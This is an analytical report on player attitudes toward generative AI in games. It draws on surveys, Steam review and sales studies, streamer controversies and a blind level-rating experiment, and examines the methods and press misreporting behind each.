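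Within hours, Poncle replied to a Reddit post about the deal. In the statement, which Rogueliker printed, the studio said that because of the news about Epic's use of AI to create game assets, "we're currently “reviewing” our collaboration with Fortnite". It promised to let people know if anything moved forward. Poncle didn't explain its concern, but PC Gamer pointed out that Epic could presumably make the *Vampire Survivors* items in the same way. Baqery's *Vampire Survivors Dev Reconsidering Fortnite Collab Over GenAI Concerns* reports that Epic has insisted it wants AI for efficiency and not for "creation". That distinction is difficult to maintain because the video shows AI helping to design characters.

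### Streamers and *The Relic*

Publishers give streamers and YouTubers early copies because their videos sell games. These videos also let thousands of viewers inspect a game's art before release, as happened with *The Relic: First Guardian*. The game is a Soulslike, a demanding action game in the style of *Dark Souls*, made by Project Cloud Games, a Korean team of twelve. Its publisher, Perp Games, sent a preview version to almost anyone who makes videos about Soulslikes. The campaign seemed to work, as more than 250,000 people added the game to their wishlists.

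But several of those video makers, including Iron Pineapple and FightinCowboy, suspected that AI had made some of what they saw. Parker (2026), in *Director Of New Soulslike Says ‘No AI Used In The Final Game’*, lists artwork, item icons, text and dialogue among the things that looked wrong to them. When an interviewer from the site *Thumb Wars* asked the director, In-Hyeok Park, about this, he replied that the team had used AI early on for a few pieces of loading-screen art and a handful of icons, and that "one or two elements" might remain in the preview. He said that the finished game would have none and that the voices had never involved AI.

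The YouTubers were probably right about some of the pictures, and they got more information from the studio than its Steam page offered, which had no AI disclosure. Park also said, apparently without noticing the problem, that AI had helped translate the text, which his staff then checked and edited. Valve's rules cover edited AI translations just as they cover retouched AI pictures, so the game probably needed a disclosure.

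The suspicions about the voices are harder to judge, because bad acting or poor recording can also sound robotic. A reviewer for RPGFan called the quest givers' speech "robotic garbage" and blamed AI, although Park had denied this. Viola (2026), reviewing an early PlayStation 5 copy, listed AI-generated art among the game's faults and gave it 30 out of 100. The dispute may not have hurt the studio much, because critics complained mainly of bugs and poor performance. Their scores averaged 58 on OpenCritic's page *The Relic*.

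Some streamers defend AI. In January 2024, when *Palworld* was suspected of using it, the popular streamer Asmongold said he was "completely okay" with AI if the game was fun, according to The Mary Sue. He added that only the opinions of people buying the product mattered, not those of artists. Game artists were furious, and EarlyGame quotes an especially rude reply from the lead character artist of *Dead by Daylight*. Pocketpair, the studio behind *Palworld*, denied having used AI.

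Asmongold took the same side in June 2025, when he defended the YouTuber MrBeast for offering a tool that made video thumbnails with AI. Dexerto's *Asmongold defends MrBeast amid “forced” hate over AI YouTube thumbnails* reports that other YouTubers attacked the tool, and one accused MrBeast of "ruining YouTube". The tool affected their own trade, so they were no longer speaking only as players.

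### Do players take their objections from artists?

Players often repeat what artists and actors say. The site mxdwn notes that criticism of Activision and of Behaviour Interactive, the maker of *Dead by Daylight*, centred on jobs and the environment, two of the three main objections in the GDC survey. A critic of Asmongold quoted by Sportskeeda cared less about *Palworld* than about studios using AI while they laid people off. Artists and actors also supply evidence. For example, a voice actor found the podcast that started the dispute over *The Finals*.

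Players object more to AI-generated art than to AI-written code, and this distinction may also come from developers. Programmers are nearly as gloomy about AI as artists are, but in written answers to GDC, some developers accepted it for code and prototypes while rejecting it for creative work. Players could also have made the distinction on their own, since they see a game's art but never its code.

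Players do not seem to have simply followed developers, however, because their views have changed much less. The Daily Perspective's *Most Gamers Don't Care About AI, But Developers Are Walking Away* (2026) reports that 25% of US players would refuse a game that used generative AI or be less likely to buy it, up from 22% in early 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of developers with a negative view of generative AI almost tripled. The two surveys asked different questions, and a player can think AI is bad for the industry and still buy the game. Even so, the developers' change of mind seems to have had little effect on what most players say they will buy.

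Players also influence developers. Pocketpair avoids AI largely because its customers dislike it, and many of the independent developers in GamesRadar's second feature feared for their reputations. The Polish designer Adrian Chmielarz told PCGamesN that an artist had painted a picture for him and used Photoshop's AI for some finishing touches. Chmielarz had the artist redo it without AI, knowing it would take longer and cost more. He wanted the work to have a "human connection", and he had also imagined how players would react to AI assets: "People - not everybody - would absolutely hate it."

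## How many players object, and to which uses?

Estimates of the share of players who object to generative AI in games range from under 10% to 85%, so either side can cite a survey. In the summer of 2026, *The Numbers Are In* (Sarnowski, 2026) reported that gamers were against AI. Within two weeks, GamesRadar+ published *Survey finds only 31% of Steam users have a problem with AI*. The surveys conflict less than such headlines suggest, because their questions and respondents differed.

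### The most hostile result

Quantic Foundry, a company that studies why people play games, found the strongest opposition. Its Gamer Motivation Profile questionnaire gives players a report on what they enjoy in games. From October to December 2025, the company invited people who had just read their report to answer optional questions, several of them about generative AI, and 1,799 did so. Of these, 85% had a negative attitude to the use of generative AI in games, and 63% chose the most negative answer. Another 7.6% were positive, according to Tech4Gamers' *63% Of Gamers Are Highly Negative Towards Generative AI*. The company had rarely seen such lopsided answers in years of surveying players.

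Several news sites overstated the number of people who answered the survey's questions about AI by a factor of about a thousand. They gave the figure as 1.75 million, which is roughly how many people have taken the Gamer Motivation Profile over the years. In fact, 1,799 people answered the AI questions, which would be plenty if those people were typical.

The respondents were not typical players. According to GamesMarket, 90% played on PC, only 30% played on phones, and 95% counted as "core" or "hardcore" players. Four in five were between 18 and 34. Mobile games bring in about half of the industry's revenue, so a large part of the gaming public was underrepresented. The respondents took the survey to get a report on their own tastes, so a strong interest in games probably drew them in, rather than anger about AI.

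### Surveys with milder results

In a December 2025 survey by the market research firm Circana, about a quarter of US players said they would refuse a game made with generative AI or be less likely to buy it. The survey covered AI-made art, dialogue, text, music and voices. Fewer than 10% would be more interested in such a game, according to Outlook Respawn's *Do Gamers Care About GenAI?*. More than half were neutral, as theGeek's *Most Players Do Not Care Much About Generative AI in Video Games* reports, and the rest were unsure. Circana's analyst Mat Piscatella concluded that a "vocal minority" opposed the technology, while most players "don't currently care that much either way".

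MIDiA, another research firm, had found even less opposition a year earlier. It surveyed a representative sample of 6,300 players in nine countries, including the US, Germany, Japan and Mexico, in the third quarter of 2024 (Elliott, 2025, *New research*). About 19% saw developers' use of generative AI negatively and 20% positively. The other 60% said they were neutral as long as the game was good.

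The newsletter GameDiscoverCo published the most recent of these polls in July 2026. It asked about 3,800 Steam players whether they would buy a game made with generative AI. 3DM's *调查称玩家对游戏AI内容矛盾！90％会看有没有 70％会接受* (2026), a report in Chinese, lists the answers: 23.4% had no problem with it, 19.6% found it acceptable, 25.6% were neutral, 23.3% were not keen, and 8.1% would never consider such a game. In total, 43% were untroubled and 31% objected, so the headlines depended on how editors counted the neutral quarter.

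GameDiscoverCo warned that the respondents were keener than the average Steam user. In February, Bloomberg called PC gamers "obstinately hostile" to AI, a description that fits Quantic Foundry's volunteers much better than this group. The respondents were still wary, though. About 44% said they looked carefully at whether a game used AI, and another 44% or so glanced at the disclosure. Three quarters doubted that publishers declared everything, according to 3DM's *Steam玩家关于使用AI游戏购买欲调查 四成玩家承认不介意* (2026). More people check carefully than object, so some must want to know about AI without necessarily holding it against a game.

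The lowest figures come from the consultancy BCG's *Video Gaming Report 2026* (Pagano, Paizanis and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,972 players. In that survey, 10% of adults had a negative view of AI-generated art and animation, compared with 7% for storylines and quests and 5% for computer-controlled characters and their dialogue.

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Negative | Positive |
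|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantic Foundry, late 2025 | 1,799 volunteers, mostly keen PC players | Attitude | 85% | 7.6% |
| GameDiscoverCo, July 2026 | About 3,800 keen Steam players | Willingness to buy | 31.4% | 43% untroubled |
| Circana, December 2025 | US players | Interest in buying | Just over 25% | Under 10% |
| MIDiA, 2024 | 6,300 players in nine countries | Attitude, with its effect on buying | 19% | 20% |
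| BCG, 2025 | 2,972 players | View of particular uses | 5–10% of adults | – |

### Why the figures are so far apart

Differences in who was surveyed explain some of the gap, though probably less than they seem to. Quantic Foundry and GameDiscoverCo both surveyed PC gaming enthusiasts, yet 85% objected in Quantic Foundry's survey and 31% in GameDiscoverCo's. MIDiA found that people who play every day were also mostly neutral.

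The results seem to depend more on the question than on who answered it. In the three surveys about buying, 19%, just over 25% and 31% of respondents objected, a narrow range for such different groups. Quantic Foundry asked only about attitudes, and a player can detest AI-made art and still want a particular game. Piscatella's reading of the Circana figures also goes a little too far, since someone who says AI would make no difference to a purchase may still care about it. MIDiA's neutral answer is even harder to interpret, because it included the condition that the game was good, and many critics of AI could have agreed to that.

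Poor data may also explain part of the gap. Quantic Foundry (2025) had earlier criticized the paid panels from which market researchers often recruit. It cited a study by the firm Rep Data that found signs of fraud, such as software that disguises a respondent's location, in an average of 29% of panel respondents. It assumed that at least another 10% answer carelessly to collect the fee. Quantic Foundry doesn't pay its respondents, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the problem is real. Even so, poor data can't explain the whole gap. If four in ten of Circana's answers were worthless and none of those was negative, objectors would still make up only about 42% of the genuine respondents, half of Quantic Foundry's figure.

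The main reason for BCG's results is probably how players imagined the technology. Pagano and colleagues acknowledge that players were judging features they had not yet experienced. The examples that pleased younger players were characters who behave like real friends and quests too complex for people to script, neither of which involves artists losing work. A 35-year-old American interviewed by MIDiA, who called himself "fiercely defensive about creative jobs", did not object to AI that adds trees to a scene, but would not play a game whose use of AI might cut jobs. Another interviewee, who worked in the industry, was generally in favour of AI, provided that the savings went into better games or lower prices and not to shareholders.

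The same person could therefore give opposite answers to a question about clever characters and one about replacing writers. None of these surveys reports answers to both questions from the same players, so the size of the effect is unknown. BCG itself expected opinion to worsen quickly if low-quality AI games flooded the market.

### Which uses players mind most

The surveys agree more on which uses players dislike than on how many players object. Quantic Foundry's respondents were most negative about artwork, music, sound effects, stories and dialogue. Art and animation also met the most resistance in BCG's survey, though that resistance was small. GameDiscoverCo's respondents disagreed most about graphics, voices and stories, according to PlayGround.ru's *68,6% пользователей Steam не против ИИ в играх*.

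Quantic Foundry's respondents objected least to dynamic difficulty adjustment, in which a game becomes easier or harder depending on how well the player is doing. About 26% were positive about using generative AI for this, 24% were neutral, and half were opposed. Games have adjusted their difficulty with ordinary code for decades, and artists and writers don't do that job, so many of these respondents seem to have objected to generative AI wherever it appeared, though others distinguished between uses.

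*Negotiating Legitimacy* (Ghosh, Chakraborty and Mukherjee, 2026) found similar distinctions in Reddit comments. In its preliminary results, commenters judged a company's use of AI both by how well it worked and by whether it was morally appropriate. Who the developer is can matter as much as what the AI is used for. One reader of Quantic Foundry's post, a 40-year-old hobby artist, welcomed AI that would let small studios write stories with many branches, but said she would distrust a big studio that relied on it for art. Another reader said Quantic Foundry should also ask about programming, since players never see that use. Without such a question, the survey cannot confirm the pattern in the public disputes, where AI-written code drew little criticism.

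### Women, teenagers and people who like stories

Women were more hostile to generative AI than men in both surveys that report a difference. In Quantic Foundry's survey, female and non-binary players were about 25–30% more likely than men to choose the most negative answer. MIDiA also found women more negative, in a sample chosen to represent players in general. Quantic Foundry's respondents were 65% male, so its overall result was probably slightly milder than it would have been with more women.

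Findings conflict on whether younger or older players are more hostile to generative AI. Quantic Foundry found younger players more hostile, with only 3% of those aged 13 to 17 positive about it, compared with 7% of those aged 18 to 24 and 22% of those over 45. MIDiA, however, found that players over 55 were more likely to be negative than positive. BCG describes children and young adults as much more receptive than older players, and often enthusiastic.

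Quantic Foundry's most striking figures are its least reliable, because they come from very few people. According to GamesMarket's breakdown, about 70 respondents were under 18 and about 36 were 45 or older, so the 3% represents two or three teenagers and the 22% about eight older players. The result for 18- to 24-year-olds is much more reliable because it comes from nearly 600 people, but nearly all of them were enthusiasts. Young people who take a questionnaire about their gaming motives may well think differently from those who mainly play *Roblox* with their friends. The surveys don't support a general claim that young people reject AI in games, or that they welcome it.

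Players' tastes in games made little difference to their attitudes to generative AI. Those who like gaining levels and better equipment were slightly more favourable, with a correlation of 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Those who care about stories, or about design and customisation, were slightly more negative (−0.12 in each case). Quantic Foundry found that differences between men and women did not explain these links. But a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in attitudes, so even players who like gaining levels and equipment were generally against generative AI.

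### Has opinion become worse?

Quantic Foundry thinks players have become more negative about generative AI, based on two comparable surveys. In the first, run between April and December 2024, players rated a variety of game features, and 46% were negative about "AI-generated quests/dialogue". In late 2025 the company asked about quests and dialogue separately, and 77% were negative about quests and 83% about dialogue.

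The rise is believable, but its size is not reliable. In 2024 quests and dialogue shared one entry in a list of game features. In 2025 they were in a group of questions about generative AI, and respondents may have answered with the whole controversy in mind, especially since players were arguing about *Arc Raiders* and *Black Ops 7* that autumn. Such changes can shift answers a lot, though probably not by more than 30 points. Over roughly the same period, Circana's share of reluctant buyers rose by only about three points. Its neutral group also grew, because far fewer people were unsure. Many players who made up their minds during that time seem to have decided that AI would not affect what they bought.

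Bain's *Gaming Report* (2026) suggests that opinion has since softened. Bain, a consultancy, surveyed 5,339 players worldwide in June 2026. Of these, 42% were more comfortable with the industry's use of AI than a year before, 44% felt the same, and fewer than one in seven were less comfortable. Among players aged 13 to 17, 59% were more comfortable. Bain takes this as a sign that studios can adopt AI with less risk to their reputation.

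But these answers measure how players' feelings about AI changed, not how much they like or dislike it. A player who hated AI last year and only dislikes it now counts as more comfortable, while one who hates it as much as before falls in the 44%. The question also covered AI in general, so it could include uses that never caused a dispute. Bain's results don't show how many players would accept AI-made art or voices.

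Quantic Foundry's 2024 survey found that 79% of players were negative about blockchain games, in which players typically buy and trade items as digital tokens. That is close to the 85% who were negative about generative AI a year later, so AI is not alone in provoking this much hostility. In the company's discussion of the results, blockchain games are the closest example to a way of charging players. The discussion doesn't mention loot boxes, paid cosmetics or price rises, so there is no direct measure of whether players dislike AI more than the practices that became normal.

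### What can be said about "most players"?

Most of the enthusiasts who answered Quantic Foundry's survey hate generative AI, but no broad survey shows that most players do. Players' willingness to buy games that use it doesn't show that most don't care, either. Among developers, Lane (2026) reports in *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report* that more than half still think the technology is bad for the industry.

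Most players say that AI alone would not stop them from buying a game they wanted, though what they say may not match what they buy. Few ask for AI-made assets. In Circana's survey, players whom AI made reluctant to buy outnumbered those it attracted by more than two to one. A publisher that adds AI-made art is therefore unlikely to win customers with the art itself, and has to save enough money or time to make up for those it puts off.

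## What do Steam reviews and sales show about games that disclose AI?

On Steam, games that disclose AI get worse reviews than other games and seem to sell fewer copies. Both gaps are a check on what players say in surveys. It is hard to tell how much of either gap comes from AI itself, because games that disclose it also tend to be cheaper and newer, and may come from weaker developers.

### Half a million reviews

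Bazzaz and Cooper collected 508,192 English-language reviews, about a third of them for games that disclose AI and the rest for games that players had tagged as procedurally generated. They chose this comparison because players have long accepted procedural generation. Players recommended the AI games in 68.4% of reviews and the procedurally generated games in 86.3%. The gap was similar when a language model classified the reviews by their wording, with 53% positive for the AI games and 69% for the others.

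A few notorious games could have produced this result, so Bazzaz and Cooper also averaged the text scores for each game with at least ten reviews. The AI games still scored lower. This test shows that the difference extends across many games, but not how large it is for a typical one.

Procedurally generated games have other advantages over the AI games, however. Players have to vote for that tag, so games that nobody cared about tend not to have it. The tagged games also cost more on average ($14.70 against $10.23 for the AI games, counting only paid games). Many have had years of updates, whereas most of the AI games came out in 2024 or 2025. Players criticised *No Man's Sky* for its empty, repetitive planets when it came out in 2016, but its developer kept improving it, and in 2025 it won The Game Awards' prize for best ongoing game for the second time. The gap of 17.9 points therefore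 doesn't show how much a game would lose by using AI instead of human artists.

The gap also varies a great deal between kinds of games:

| Reviews included | AI games, % recommended | Procedurally generated games, % recommended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.4 | 86.3 | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 78.9 | 86.9 | 8.0 |
| Free games | 50.1 | 83.1 | 33.0 |
| Early Access (on sale unfinished) | 77.8 | 85.8 | 8.0 |
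| Full releases | 65.7 | 86.8 | 21.1 |
| Reviewers with at least two hours of play | 79.5 | 91.0 | 11.5 |
| Action | 60.3 | 87.8 | 27.5 |
| Role-playing | 65.0 | 87.0 | 22.1 |
| Strategy | 67.5 | 86.2 | 18.6 |
| Massively multiplayer | 61.3 | 77.8 | 16.5 |
| Indie | 78.0 | 86.1 | 8.1 |
| Casual | 78.4 | 84.8 | 6.4 |
| Adventure | 80.5 | 82.8 | 2.3 |
| Simulation | 73.8 | 75.4 | 1.6 |
| "Free-to-play" as the genre | 74.5 | 73.1 | −1.4 |

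Free AI games did worst, and Bazzaz and Cooper think this is because players judge AI harshly in games that already look cheap to make. Players who dislike AI may also read the disclosure and decide not to buy a paid game, but still try a free one, so more of them end up reviewing free games. If so, the 78.9% for paid games leaves out some of the opposition.

The genre figures seem to contradict this, since free-to-play is the only genre in which AI games did slightly better than procedurally generated ones. This is probably because the study gave each game only one genre. A free shooter would then count as an action game, and the free-to-play row would cover only games with no more specific genre listed first. That would also help explain why AI games have their lowest rate in action. The price split is the better guide to free games because it covers all of them, although a few heavily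 reviewed games could account for much of the result.

Early Access games lost much less than finished ones. Some reviewers assumed that the AI art was a placeholder and gave the developer the benefit of the doubt. Reviewers of AI games had played for a median of about two and a half hours, compared with more than six hours for procedurally generated games. Excluding reviews written in a player's first two hours raises the AI games' rate by 10.4 points and the other games' by 4.3. Many players who criticized the AI games evidently gave up on them quickly, perhaps because they spotted AI art or because the games were bad.

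### What the regression adds

Bazzaz and Cooper then used logistic regression, a standard method for separating the effects of several factors on a yes-or-no outcome. They included whether a game was free, whether it was in Early Access and how long the reviewer had played. With these factors taken into account, the odds ratio for AI was 0.63, meaning that AI games got 37% fewer thumbs up for each thumbs down than other games.

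For paid games, multiplying the odds of a recommendation by 0.63 lowers the recommendation rate by only about six percentage points. Paid procedurally generated games had a rate of 86.9%, or about 6.6 thumbs up for each thumbs down. Multiplying 6.6 by 0.63 gives about 4.2, which is a rate of 81%. For free games, the model multiplies the odds by a further 0.36, and the rate falls from 83% to about 53%. Without adjusting for Early Access and playing time, the odds ratio for paid games is 0.56, so those two factors explain only a small part of the gap.

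The stated error range is narrow, from 0.62 to 0.64, because the model used hundreds of thousands of reviews. But reviews of the same game tend to resemble each other, and the study covers only about 11,000 games, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The regression also leaves out genre, the developer's experience and the quality of the game. It does include playing time as a separate cause, which could hide part of AI's effect, because players who quit in disgust at AI art will have short playing times.

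### Few reviewers mention AI

Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI, and 49.5% of those recommended the game. These reviews are too few to explain why players recommended AI games less often than procedurally generated ones. Without them, the recommendation rate for AI games would rise from 68.4% to about 69.3%, still 17 points below the rate for procedurally generated games. Players who left negative reviews without mentioning AI either disliked something unrelated to AI or disliked AI-made content without calling it that. The 4.7% may be too high, because the keywords that Bazzaz and Cooper used to pick reviews for closer reading included plain "ai", which players also use for computer-controlled enemies.

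For that closer reading, the researchers took the most upvoted suitable review of each game and drew a sample of 600 of these, deliberately making 70% of them negative. The sample is therefore useful for identifying the reasons players give, but not for estimating how common each one is. They sorted the reasons into five themes.

Reviewers mainly complained that AI-made content showed nobody had cared about the game. Those who recognised several assets as AI-made began to doubt the rest of the game, including parts that people may have made. Some thought it unfair to charge for AI-made content, and one was furious at being asked for $126. A few blamed bugs on AI-written code.

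Other reviewers objected on principle, even when they liked the game. One player thought a game was nearly perfect but gave it a thumbs down because AI had made some of the background decoration. Another did the same to a free game that was "reasonably fun", arguing that each unopposed use of AI art makes the next one more acceptable. Many said they would prefer rougher art made by a person. The researchers found it hard to separate this theme from complaints about quality, because a reviewer who writes only "AI slop" could mean either.

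A third group accepted AI where they thought it suited the game. One reviewer approved of a developer who had used it to sharpen the game's original artwork. Another enjoyed a storytelling game in which a language model plays an arrogant king who mocks the player's efforts. A fourth group distrusted developers who had played down their use of AI, such as one who claimed to use it only for "reference and inspiration" in a game full of malformed hands. A few players wanted more AI. One thought a developer could have used it to fix a bad translation within two hours.

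### Do labelled games attract more criticism of AI?

Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, compared games that carry an AI disclosure with similar games that don't. The second group came from the same store categories and excluded very obscure and very popular titles. They searched the negative reviews for words such as "generative", "stolen", "soulless" and "lazy". These words appeared at a rate of 22.3% for the games with the disclosure and 17.2% for the others, a difference of 5.07 percentage points.

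The difference could be due to chance. The researchers redrew their sample of games 10,000 times and got an interval from −2.97 to 12.90 points, which includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference. Of the original 602 games, only 70 labelled and 19 unlabelled ones had the 30 negative reviews needed for this comparison, and 19 is too few for a precise estimate. The gap is wider on a second measure, the share of negative reviews with at least one of the words (24.3% against 14.4%), but the paper gives no interval for it. The paper's conclusion that labelled games attract more AI-related criticism is therefore stronger than its main test supports.

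The word list is also rather imprecise. Players called games lazy long before generative AI existed, which helps to explain why so many reviews of unlabelled games matched. Some of those games may also contain undeclared AI-made assets. Even a clear difference between labelled and unlabelled games would be unsurprising, since players can see on the store page that a labelled game used AI.

### How researchers estimate sales

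Valve doesn't publish sales figures, so researchers instead count reviews, which are public and generally increase with sales. fragwyz uses a common rule of thumb that a game sells about 30 copies for each review. By that rule, a $10 game with 100 reviews would have sold about 3,000 copies and earned about $30,000 before discounts and Steam's 30% share. Such estimates can be badly wrong for a single game but are more useful for comparing large groups of games, provided buyers in both groups are equally likely to write a review.

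That condition may not hold here. If AI makes buyers angry enough to write reviews they otherwise wouldn't, AI games will have more reviews per copy sold, and the real sales gap will be larger than it appears. The gap will be smaller than it appears if AI games leave more of their buyers too indifferent to write a review.

Most games earn almost nothing by this measure, with or without AI. fragwyz estimates that the median game with any reviews has made about $300, while the top 1% of games earn about 94% of all revenue. Games that disclose AI reach 100 reviews only 55% as often as other games released in the same month, and that ratio hasn't risen in two years. Their share of all copies sold has grown from 3–6% in 2024 to 10–27% since late 2025, mainly because there are many more of them, but it is still below their share of new releases.

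### Game Oracle's estimate

Ross Burton, who heads data analysis at the market research company Game Oracle, tried to isolate the effect of AI on sales. In *AI in Games*, Burton (2025) tried to estimate how many more or fewer reviews a game would get if its developer used AI than if they didn't. Burton counted reviews from the first month after release, because most games sell best then, and included only paid games released between January and October 2025. To decide which differences between games to adjust for, Burton first drew a diagram of everything that might affect both the decision to use AI and the number of reviews.

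Burton's analysis covered 9,879 Steam games, of which 17.9% disclosed AI, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales* puts unadjusted first-month reviews at four for AI games and seven for the others, and reports that 19.8% of the AI games had no reviews, compared with 15.2% of the others. After Burton adjusted for the publisher, the developer's experience, the type of game and the release date, AI games had about 53% fewer reviews than comparable games.

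This penalty fell mainly on stronger developers. Burton put the loss of sales at 40% to 60% for "good" studios, as quoted in Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals*, while AI made no difference for low-quality games. An average of 53% is hard to reconcile with no effect on weak games unless it gives most weight to games with many reviews. It is best read as an estimate for games with a real chance of selling, since a game that would get two reviews anyway has few sales to lose.

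Some press reports misreported these results. Feedbagel (2026) gives the sample as 16,554 games, which is probably the number of 2025 releases before Burton excluded free games and some others. It also says review scores were 53% poorer, when Burton found 53% fewer reviews. Tech4Gamers says that 21% of the games in the analysis disclosed AI, but Burton gives that figure for all of the year's releases up to November. PC Gamer writes that Burton filtered out "purely commercial releases", when the study was limited to commercial ones.

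*Study of 10,000 Steam Games Shows AI-Assisted Titles Underperform* (Garcia) reports 4 reviews for games that disclose AI and 14 for other games, with ratings of 74% and 80%. Notebookcheck and Tech4Gamers both report smaller gaps, with 4 reviews against 7 and ratings of 84.6% against 88.3%. Their figures are more likely to be right because the two sources agree. Both call the 4 and the 7 averages, but they are almost certainly medians, because a few hits with thousands of reviews would pull an average far above seven.

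The ratings cover games with at least 100 reviews and show a gap of less than four points, far smaller than the 17.9 points that Bazzaz and Cooper found. Madanamootoo and Alla, who have businesses in AI, likewise report a median of 85.9% positive reviews for AI games in a smaller sample, and they describe that figure as typical for Steam. These results can all be correct, because Bazzaz and Cooper included free games and pooled all the reviews, which gives popular games more weight. Suppose nine games have 100 reviews each, 86% of them positive, and a tenth has 1,000 reviews, 50% of them positive. The median game has 86% positive reviews, but only 67% of all the reviews are positive. So a typical AI game with at least 100 reviews is probably rated only a little below other games, while some widely reviewed ones do much worse.

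### Could weaker developers explain the gap?

Games that use AI could score lower than other games even if no player minded AI. In a hypothetical market, 100 games by strong developers each have a recommendation rate of 90%, and 100 games by weak developers each have a rate of 60%. All get the same number of reviews. Twenty of the strong developers' games use AI, and so do eighty of the weak developers' games, perhaps because the weak developers can't draw or can't afford an artist.

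The AI games then consist of 20 good games and 80 poor ones, with an average rate of 66%. The others are 80 good games and 20 poor ones, with an average of 84%. The 18-point gap is about the same as the one Bazzaz and Cooper found, although AI changed nobody's opinion of any game.

If researchers could tell strong developers from weak ones, they could compare games within each group and would find no gap. In practice they have to use rough signs of strength, such as earlier releases or a publisher's support. Suppose in this example that 80 of the strong developers and 20 of the weak ones are experienced, and that experience makes no difference to whether they use AI. Among the experienced developers, AI games would average 75% and the others 88%. The inexperienced group would show the same 13-point gap. Adjusting for experience would remove less than a third of the original gap, even though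 none of it comes from players' views on AI.

Burton's adjustments are limited because, according to Notebookcheck, Game Oracle could not cleanly measure budget, marketing or overall production quality, all of which affect sales. PC Gamer quotes Burton's calculation that, to explain the result away, a hidden factor would need to raise the odds of using AI by 2.7 times and also reduce reviews by 22%. But a factor that reduces reviews by 22% could not produce a 53% drop, even if every AI game had it and no other game did. The quoted figures may instead describe what it would take to make the result statistically uncertain, and a shortage of money could easily have that strong an effect. To explain the whole drop, a hidden factor would have to cut reviews by more than half, which having no marketing budget might do.

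Players' answers also suggest that objections to AI do not fully explain the drop in sales. In GameDiscoverCo's poll of keen Steam players, 31% were unwilling or reluctant to buy a game made with generative AI. If all of them refused, sales would fall by 31%, well short of the 53% drop. Unless players object more than they admit, or poor early sales make a game less visible to everyone else, much of the drop must come from differences between the games, including any harm that AI does to their quality.

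fragwyz's comparison of successes and failures points to such differences. It sets 138 AI games with at least 1,000 reviews against a random 400 with fewer than 50. The successful games were three times as likely to disclose AI voices (24% against 8%) or AI translation (18% against 6%), while the failures more often mentioned AI art. This is weak evidence that players prefer AI voices to AI pictures, since a game with spoken dialogue in several languages probably had more money behind it in the first place. The failures also tended to have shorter disclosures, and about a third of them had ten words or fewer.

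In November 2026 Automaton covered a statistical report that also found lower estimated sales for games that disclose AI. In its headline, Automaton asked whether disclosure caused the lower sales or many of these games would have failed anyway.

A better test would compare the same game before and after it adds an AI disclosure, so that its budget and quality stay roughly the same. Wiesinger and colleagues suggest this kind of research, and fragwyz's disclosure dates would help. The test would still need care, because a developer may add the label in the middle of a scandal, when reviews are already getting worse, or in the same update that adds the AI content.

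### Popular games with angry reviews

Averages are also a poor guide to the biggest games. In most quarters, the two best-selling AI games bring in about half or more of the revenue that fragwyz attributes to AI games, so one hit can change the total even if players' attitudes stay the same. *Arc Raiders*, which uses synthetic voices, sold millions of copies.

*Aion 2*, an online role-playing game from the Korean company NCSoft, had nearly 400,000 people playing at once in October 2026, while players' reviews attacked both its AI content and its shop. The player count shows that AI content doesn't necessarily keep people away from a game they want, but not how many more would have played without it. Steam reviewers give one verdict on the whole game, so when a negative review complains about both the AI and the shop, it's unclear which complaint decided the verdict or whether either alone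 would have been enough.

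## Do players object to how the assets look or to how they were made?

Players may dislike AI-made assets for their quality or for their origin, and Steam reviews often leave it unclear which. Players who object to the quality should stop once models produce pictures and voices as good as those of artists and actors, but players who object to the origin would dislike even a flawless picture if they learned that AI had made it. The two objections are hard to separate because a player who believes AI made a picture may notice faults they would forgive in an artist's work. Wiesinger and colleagues thought the criticism in Steam reviews did not seem purely technical. To separate the objections, researchers have to compare what people think of a work with what they know or believe about its maker.

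### Mario and Sokoban levels

Bazzaz and Cooper, who studied half a million Steam reviews, also ran a test in which players did not know who or what had made the levels they played. *Playing the Imitation Game* (2026) used short levels from two old games. In *Super Mario Bros.* the player runs and jumps towards an exit, and in *Sokoban* the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

For each game, Bazzaz and Cooper used 15 levels by human designers and 15 by software. A third of the software's levels came from programs that follow set constraints, a third from systems that had learned by trial and error, and a third from language models. They picked the levels at random but left out any AI-made ones that nobody could finish or that had visible faults, such as an incomplete pipe.

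They recruited 154 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and got 142 complete responses. Each participant played six levels, with a median of 42 seconds on each. After every level, participants said whether they thought a human or AI had made it. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that the level was fun, challenging, frustrating, surprising and well designed.

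Participants correctly identified whether a human or an AI had made a level 53% of the time (430 of 812 judgments). Guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50% about one time in ten. The paper also gives error rates of about 26% for both human and AI levels, which can't be right if players were wrong 47% of the time. However, the count of correct answers is consistent with the statistical test. People who played games often were more confident than others, but those who rarely played were more accurate than those who played every week or every day.

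Participants' ratings differed much more according to who they thought had made the level:

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Believed AI-made | Believed human-made |
|---|---|---|
| Fun | 2.92 | 3.72 |
| Well designed | 2.70 | 3.57 |
| Frustrating | 3.60 | 2.84 |
| Challenging | 3.88 | 3.65 |
| Surprising | 2.65 | 2.62 |

Fun ratings were about 0.6 standard deviations higher when players believed the maker was human, which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect. The gap was slightly larger for design and slightly smaller for frustration. After adjusting for the game and its true maker, Bazzaz and Cooper found that the odds of a higher fun rating were about 4.7 times as high when the player believed the maker was human. The true maker had no significant effect on any of the five ratings.

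This is good evidence that belief and enjoyment are correlated, but it is weaker evidence about the assets that start most disputes. Only the layout changed from level to level, so the study did not test pictures or voices. Most of the AI-made levels also came from methods closer to procedural generation than to the models players suspect were used for a loading screen. And participants had to think about AI before every rating, which few players do between levels of a real game.

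### Belief and enjoyment

The ratings don't show that believing AI was involved spoiled the game, because players formed that belief themselves, after playing. A dull or annoying level may have made them suspect AI. Some players reasoned this way, including one who blamed AI for a frustrating level because "an AI doesn't really care if a human is frustrated".

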